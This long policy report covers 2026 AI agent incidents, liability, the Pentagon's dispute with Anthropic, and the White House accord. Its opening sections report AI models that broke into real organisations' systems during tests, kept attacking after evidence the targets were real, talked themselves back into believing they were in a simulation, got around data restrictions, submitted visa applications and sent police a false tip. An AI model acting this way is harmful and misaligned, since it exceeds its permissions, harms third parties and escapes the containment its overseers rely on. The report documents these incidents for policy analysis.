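OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In the worst case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

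The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic finds this order somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not an experiment.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it was more worried, writing that Mythos 5 had had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make this even clearer, the model continued to take offensive actions. The distinction matters for government policy because better test environments would fix a configuration mistake, but a model that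 attacks when it has good evidence that the target is real may be dangerous in other environments too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

The next disclosures were less serious but embarrassed the government more. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw, or got around restrictions on data. The company said the practical effects were minimal and did not name the organisations affected.

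Other people soon named some of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports, citing a State Department official, that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a form that anyone can use. A spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that all 20 were incomplete and that the department processed none of them.

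Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia's police a tip about an unsolved homicide while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to recall seeing a person matching the description. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The model needed no dangerous skill to send the tip, which the police system marked as spam.

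OpenAI had similar trouble when its agents interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

| Incident | First known act | Discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Early July | By 16 July | Hugging Face |
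| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Visa applications | May | Late September | Anthropic |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic |

Only Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught an intruding agent by itself. The two victims of Anthropic's test intrusions that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Governments therefore learn of many such incidents only if the developer looks for and reports them, which helps explain their interest in making such reports mandatory.

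The administration reacted more sharply to the visa forms than to the far more serious break-in at Hugging Face. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI set up five days earlier, accused Anthropic of "fraudulent use" of government systems and told all AI companies to disclose incidents and repair the damage. It called these steps "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, named no penalty. This time the victims included the government itself, and it now had a task force whose job was to respond.

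### Who answers for an agent?

Agents shift pressure from users to developers because they can do harm that nobody intended. When a criminal misuses a model, the police can look for the criminal, and the developer can say that someone got past its safeguards. Unintended harm by an agent leaves no criminal to find and gives the developer no such defense, so people who want somebody held responsible and officials who want to prevent a repeat will both turn to the company that made the agent.

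Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, takes the simplest view of AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). This is easy to accept for the incidents of 2026, because the developer had trained the model, chosen its task and arranged the test, but it is harder to apply once customers are involved.

Suppose an insurance company uses an agent built on a hosted frontier model. A manager tells the agent to find out by morning what repairs a garage made to a client's car. The garage has accidentally left all its records open to the internet. The agent finds them, copies several hundred people's files along with the one it needs, and reports that the job is done.

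The garage was careless to leave its files unprotected, but that did not give the agent permission to take them. Open's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* describes this as an agent mistaking ability for permission, and the developer is best placed to train models not to make that mistake. The developer may also see the same fault in work for many customers, while the insurer sees only its own. If the insurer had told the agent to stay out of other companies' systems and it went in anyway, the developer would bear most of the blame.

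The insurer also has obligations, because it chose the task, set the deadline and decided what the agent could access without approval. A manager who switched off every approval step and told the agent to get the files by any means would be hard to excuse. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff do at work, and it would be odd if a company could escape that responsibility by replacing an employee with software. Making the developer pay for everything would also give customers less reason to supervise their agents and garages less reason to protect their records.

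Anthropic's tests offer a real but imperfect comparison. The partner's environment was open when it should have been closed, and some of the victims had weak passwords. Anthropic nevertheless said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This approach is sensible because it lets each party fix what it controls without waiting to settle the blame. It does not mean that Anthropic accepted all the fault, and the same report identifies checks that both companies could have made.

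Clayton's rule is too broad for assigning liability. A fairer rule would hold the developer responsible for how the model behaves when it reaches a limit, the customer for the goal and the permissions, and the third party for its own security. But his rule is probably right about whom the government will contact. A frontier model may have thousands of business customers but only one developer, and that developer can change the model for all of them.

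Knowing why an agent misbehaved would help in deciding what to restrict. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Governments already investigate air crashes in this way. Unlike the June order, such an inquiry would leave access to the model unchanged, but its findings could justify a measure similar to that order.

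### How California stopped Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed permits from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for driving without a human and the Public Utilities Commission for carrying paying passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed the company to expand. Within days, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed. The request was informal, like the later one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, and the DMV had the power to do more.

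On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, then fled. The taxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information by failing to tell officials about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor connection and had not pointed out what it contained. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

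In the crash, as in the case of the insurer and the garage, a third party's wrongdoing put the victim in danger, but the DMV did not treat that as an excuse for what the taxi did next. The company's lack of candour seems to have mattered about as much as the crash.

But the suspension was narrow. Cruise could still test cars with a human behind the wheel, and its rival Waymo continued to carry passengers in the same city. The DMV acted under published rules that set out grounds for suspension and allowed a hearing. Anthropic had much less information with which to respond in June 2026, when it received an order without an explanation of the evidence against it.

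### Rules for cars and drones since 2025

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A recall of self-driving cars is often a software update that takes no vehicle off the road. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because its software had let some of them pass stopped school buses.

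Federal policy has otherwise become more permissive as driverless taxis have spread. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a framework intended to speed up their introduction, and NHTSA later reduced some crash-reporting duties. Meanwhile, Waymo grew to hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. This fits poorly with the claim that wider deployment in dangerous settings increases pressure to intervene. One explanation is that regulators can already act against a single unsafe fleet, so they do not need to restrict the technology as a whole. Another is that Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, although the company made the comparison itself.

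Legislators have also begun to settle who is responsible when there is no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself, while the person in the car keeps duties such as insurance. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which would shift some responsibility from individual pilots to the operating company. These measures come close to Clayton's view, but they cover machines with a narrow task and an identifiable operator. Assigning responsibility is harder for a general-purpose agent, because its customers decide what to use it for.

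The US government has also restricted some cars and drones on national security grounds. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule banning the sale of passenger cars in the United States with automated-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones after an executive-branch review found that they posed an unacceptable security risk. People may still fly models the commission had already approved, and it has since exempted some foreign drones.

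| Measure | Named model or class? | Act of the executive? | Security grounds? | Changes who may use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise suspension, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waymo recall, 2025 | Yes | Partly: the company filed it | No | No |
| Rule on Chinese and Russian driving software | Yes, a class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt to approvals of foreign drones | A class of machines | Partly: an independent commission acted on an executive finding | Yes | Yes, for new models |
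| October demand for incident reports | All AI companies | Yes | Yes | No |

Routine safety regulation, even when severe, therefore does not count as similar to the June order. The distinction between safety and security matters for a forecast, though it may not matter to a passenger who cannot get a taxi. Governments have recalled cars for decades and will certainly continue to do so. Counting each recall would immediately make the prediction of more intervention true, without showing anything about frontier models.

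The rule on driving software meets the test, and the halt on drones comes close, but both restrict products because of where they come from. Under the commission's decision, a drone that a person steers throughout the flight is as much a security concern as one that flies itself. The two measures show that security controls have reached autonomous machines, but they are weak evidence that autonomy itself prompts them.

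### Companies that stop themselves

After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the research model that had led the attack and delayed its most advanced training runs. According to its *Path to Astra*, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It had also tightened controls on its research systems, though OpenAI (2026) said this reduced "research velocity". Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and in October it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

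These pauses weaken the case for an emergency order. A company knows which test to stop and can stop it within hours, whereas an official would first have to learn that the test existed. The contrast with June also suggests that stopping voluntarily may help a company avoid an order. According to officials, Anthropic had refused to pause Fable 5 before Lutnick sent his letter. OpenAI halted work on its own in July and received no known order. These are only two cases, and they involved different dangers.

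However, the companies' own explanations support outside supervision. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. A pause by one careful developer does not affect those models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem. A company that pauses also decides when to resume, relying only on its own judgement that the new safeguards are good enough while its rivals keep working.

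So far the voluntary pauses do not seem to have reduced pressure much. Anthropic had already stopped its cyber tests and published two reports on them when the task force rebuked it in October. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Cruise had voluntarily halved its fleet before the crash and still lost its permits when officials concluded it had not been frank with them. A voluntary pause makes officials somewhat more patient, but probably only until the next incident or the first sign of concealment.

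A government order to withdraw a product from customers would have prevented none of the agent incidents described above. All of them happened in developers' own tests or internal work, and the worst involved models that were not on sale. To address this danger, a government would have to influence how companies train and test models, by requiring isolation or outside inspection, or by limiting internal use. The August testing framework reportedly already limits employees' access to some models during review, so officials have at least considered limits on internal use.

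### The five questions for autonomous systems

A single self-driving car can kill a few people, and a bad software update could endanger a whole fleet at once. Software agents could cause a much wider range of harm, because hundreds of copies can work together and some have the skills to break into important systems. Their worst case is therefore close to the worst case in cybersecurity, with the added problem that there is no attacker for a government to deter or arrest.

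No other area has had as many visible incidents in 2026 as autonomous systems, and some affected government websites. None is known to have killed anyone, and the most embarrassing one caused almost no damage.

Governments can readily control vehicles, which need permits and operate in known places. A hosted agent is also easy to stop once someone notices what it is doing, but often only the developer can notice. No one can centrally shut down agents built on open-weight models.

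The US government has strong legal power over cars and drones but little over software agents. Export law was a poor fit for Fable 5 and is a worse one for a test that escapes its environment, and the demand of 9 October cites no statute. The task force has until about February to make recommendations. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, citing Bloomberg. The European Commission is better placed to act because its code of practice already covers loss of control over a model.

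Suspending one self-driving taxi company inconveniences passengers little if they can call another. Switching off a widely used software agent would interrupt work at thousands of businesses, but officials can choose narrower measures, such as requiring a person to approve payments or official forms.

For cars and drones, more suspensions and recalls are nearly certain, and security bans on Chinese products may well widen. For agents, the most likely next steps are requirements to report incidents and isolate tests, along with private requests to delay a model after a serious escape. Such a request would count as a similar intervention if it kept the model from users. A public recall is much less likely unless an agent that customers already use seriously harms people outside the company that deployed it.

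## Military uses: the state as regulator and as customer

A government that fears what criminals or foreign powers could do with a model wants to limit it. If its own armed forces use the model, it may also want to remove limits the developer has set. Officials may therefore restrict a model, as the US Commerce Department did in June, or try to obtain one for the state on better terms.

Officials who want a model can ask for it, write conditions into a contract or, as the strongest intervention, compel the developer to supply it. They can also threaten the developer's other business to make it give way. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried this with Anthropic in February 2026.

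### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The fairly permissive terms for Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version, allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

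The limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two limits.

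Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for different reasons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and a better model might remove that objection. Its main objection to mass surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would become a stronger objection as models improved.

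On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

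At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems.

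Negotiations were still under way. On the same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude a risky supplier, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
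|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
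| Effect | Designation blocked | Exclusion in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the government's measures in March. In her final ruling, she noted that Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 to deal with sabotage of sensitive military systems, and she found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The Pentagon had based its whole case on a four-page memo. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

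The other statute, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Hegseth needed only a reasonable concern. The judges accepted his concern because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out an operation the Pentagon might carry out. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people could die. The dissenting judge thought that this statute also required malicious intent.

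The evidence for that concern was thin. The refusals were probably those Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory update it.

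The difference between the statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin could point to Michael's memo, which says the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and to the years in which the Pentagon had accepted the same limits. The majority could point to the ultimatum, which concerned a contract term. Hegseth was probably responding to both Anthropic's public criticism and its refusal of the term. The two motives are hard to separate because a supplier that the government can punish for refusing a term will seldom refuse silently.

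### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon may order Claude removed from its systems and its contractors' work. It set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and related action by several agencies.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,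 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post relaying the interview, quotes him as saying that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In May, Michael had described Mythos as a separate national security matter for the whole government. Officials have therefore kept working with Anthropic on cyber defence while excluding it from military supply.

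### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that an elected government decides how to fight and answers to voters and courts for it, whereas a software company answers to its owners. Michael also says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to phone the company to request an exception to one of its limits, which nobody would want to do during a missile attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

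Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company's position on weapons resembles that of a parachute maker who refuses to approve jumps from heights it has never tested, but on surveillance Anthropic was also judging what the government should be allowed to do.

Thayer's argument is a good reason to end a contract. It is also a reason to keep Claude out of weapons that other companies build for the Pentagon, since a subcontractor's use of Claude would bring back the same limits. It does not justify cutting off a company's unrelated customers, and Lin found that section 3252 did not give Hegseth the power to do so. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue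 by billions of dollars.

The meaning of "all lawful uses" can also change after a developer accepts the phrase, and the customer decides part of that meaning. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### The new contract terms

On 9 January 2026, before the dispute became a public fight, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which handles much of the buying for civilian agencies, proposed similar terms for those agencies' contracts, including an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose. If such terms become standard, a developer that wants federal business will have little room to set its own contractual limits.

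Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the standard before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract referred to existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would keep its technical safeguards. After criticism, it added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

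Amodei was writing about a rival on the day he lost a customer, which may have affected his judgment. OpenAI's approach has one advantage, which is that a technical safeguard can work even where the developer cannot see what the customer is doing, whereas the limits on Claude Gov depended entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. That advantage depends largely on whether OpenAI can keep a safeguard in place when the Pentagon finds it inconvenient, and the public has little way of knowing whether it can.

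Some staff at these companies disagreed with their employers' choices. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google wrote in their personal capacities.

### Could the government compel supply?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The act clearly covers priority orders for goods a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may usually reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale.

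Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms, since every version of its Pentagon policy had contained them. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same product and that only the written terms would change. That answer is fairly strong for Claude Gov as it stood, but much weaker if the model itself refuses a task, because the company's engineers would then have to train a different model against their will.

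In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled, in what is now the leading precedent, that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act does give a president authority from Congress, so a court would have to decide how far it extends.

Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a military can depend on a product and also fear that its maker will withhold it. But it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply more software.

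The government is unlikely to force a developer to supply the military while other capable developers accept the Pentagon's terms. It would be more likely to do so if one company had a large lead in something the military urgently needed, or if several companies refused the terms at once.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

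Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, which targets it may attack and how long it runs. The guns that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a warship work this way, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though many people read it that way. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than the directive, which permits the kind of weapon Anthropic refused to support.

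Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. They can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive also exempts some weapons, including certain defensive systems that a person supervises.

On the scale of interventions, Congress has mostly made demands for information, directed at the Pentagon instead of a developer. Recent defence authorization acts require the Pentagon to report its approvals of autonomous weapons and changes to the directive, and the act signed in December 2025 also requires notice of waivers. These requirements do not stop the Pentagon from changing its policy, but they make it harder to do so unnoticed.

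The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, largely because EU members keep responsibility for their own security. A model sold to both banks and armies is still subject to the act in its civilian uses. The European Commission could order a recall if the model endangered the public, but it could not supervise how an army used it.

### The UN talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so an attacker using one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. This makes it hard to be sure in advance that an attack will be legal.

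Governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. The convention's seventh review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

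About 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. One diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

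That judgement seems fair. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and they now have a mandate to write one. But the countries that build many of the weapons can still stop it from binding them.

Some observers want to negotiate elsewhere, as the countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Most of the world joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and several European countries near Russia have recently decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise attract many members but not the main producers. Even if they all joined, the treaty would regulate weapons and their use and, unlike the June order, would probably leave access to general-purpose models unchanged.

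### Does military use increase the pressure?

The general argument is that pressure on governments to intervene will grow as models enter settings where mistakes can kill. War is such a setting, but the argument depends on the public learning of failures and on someone other than the user being able to respond.

Secrecy undermines the first assumption. Armed forces rarely publish how they chose a target, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model, an analyst or old information caused a mistake. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that people made the final decisions. Even if that is true, the assurance does not show how closely those people checked what the tools proposed.

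The second assumption fails because the Pentagon writes the American rules for its own weapons. After a failure, its officials would be more likely to change the instructions for using a tool than to restrict it, because they had approved it and their soldiers might be relying on it.

The Patriot air-defence system, though not a frontier model, shows how an armed force may respond even when its weapon kills its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and, about ten days later, an American one, killing three airmen in all. A Pentagon advisory board later criticised how far crews had relied on automatic operation. The Army changed its procedures and kept the system.

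Those deaths became public partly because an ally was involved, and Britain held its own inquiry. Allies can also press for limits in negotiations. Belgium, a NATO member, was among seven countries that formally proposed talks on a binding treaty before the Geneva conference.

Lawsuits can reveal some of what is kept secret. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the documents behind its decision only after the company sued, and much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the California case. But judges are reluctant to interfere during a war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply.

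Staff protests have had mixed results. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage. Google let the contract end, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Protest can lead a company to stop supplying the military, but it has much less influence when rivals are willing to take the work.

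Military deployment directly increases one kind of pressure, because commanders who depend on a model have more reason to worry about the developer's terms and to act against a developer that will not change them. The dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more widely. The general argument is therefore right that pressure grows, but it omits that much of this pressure is to obtain the model.

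Restrictions are more likely to fall on foreign armed forces than on the American military. The June order warned about Chinese and Russian military intelligence users while American forces continued to use frontier models.

### The five questions for military uses

In the worst case, a model could help kill large numbers of civilians through bad targeting, or give leaders false information in a crisis between nuclear powers. Many commands may also use the same few models, so those commands could make the same mistake at once.

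The war in Iran and the Anthropic dispute have drawn wide attention to military AI. The public can see far less of how the models perform, so a serious failure could stay unknown for years or come out only through a leak, a lawsuit or an ally's inquiry.

Contracts are the main means of controlling military uses of AI. Before signing, a developer can refuse a use or insist on a safeguard. Afterwards its influence may fall sharply, because it may not have access to a model on a classified network. The Pentagon can control what its own units and contractors use, but no outside body has comparable power over the Pentagon. Once a foreign army has copied an open-weight model, nobody can centrally withdraw it.

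The US government's legal power to exclude a supplier is stronger than it was before September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could apply to other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The government's power to compel a developer to remove such restrictions remains doubtful.

The military loses little by excluding one developer if a rival is equally good, though contractors may have to rebuild their products. Banning all business with that developer would hurt many companies that have no connection to weapons. Limits on how soldiers use a model could lead to deaths if they slow a defence, but they could also save lives by preventing a wrongful strike.

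The government will very likely intervene further to obtain models, mostly through standard contract terms, and the Pentagon will probably threaten exclusion again if a developer resists. That threat would weaken if the full appeals court reversed the September ruling. New limits on the military's own use of frontier models are much less likely without a failure too public to deny. They would probably require stricter human supervision and leave the model in service.

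## When pressure leads to action and when it does not

Pressure on the US government to control frontier models kept growing after June 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, and Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about AI. But no second export order against a model has become public. Since September the administration has mostly asked developers to supervise themselves and report their own accidents.

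### What the White House and the Justice Department did

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for all AI.) Under the one-page accord, a developer monitors its models during training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works and send their reports to an independent committee of the board. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, but not military use. Developers are also asked to stop their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.

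These promises are loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both pass while testing for different things. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring note that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. The new accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The audits could still matter, because a critical report would give directors, prosecutors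 or legislators specific findings to act on.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, Stan reports, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Chemical weapons could fall under dual-use applications and runaway agents under model control, but military use again has no heading of its own.

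The Force's most concrete project is a system through which developers would tell the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Clayton says the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering making such reports mandatory. Michael, who is in charge of building the system, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and still calls the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its own failures to an opponent, which gives it a reason to report as little as the rules allow. If the system works, officials will regularly receive the kind of finding that Amazon brought them in June. Seeing many reports may teach them that most jailbreaks are minor, or it may give them more reasons to send letters.

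The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force's duties include organising the department's AI cases, recommending which threats to pursue first, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes the task force's targets as foreign state actors, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI.

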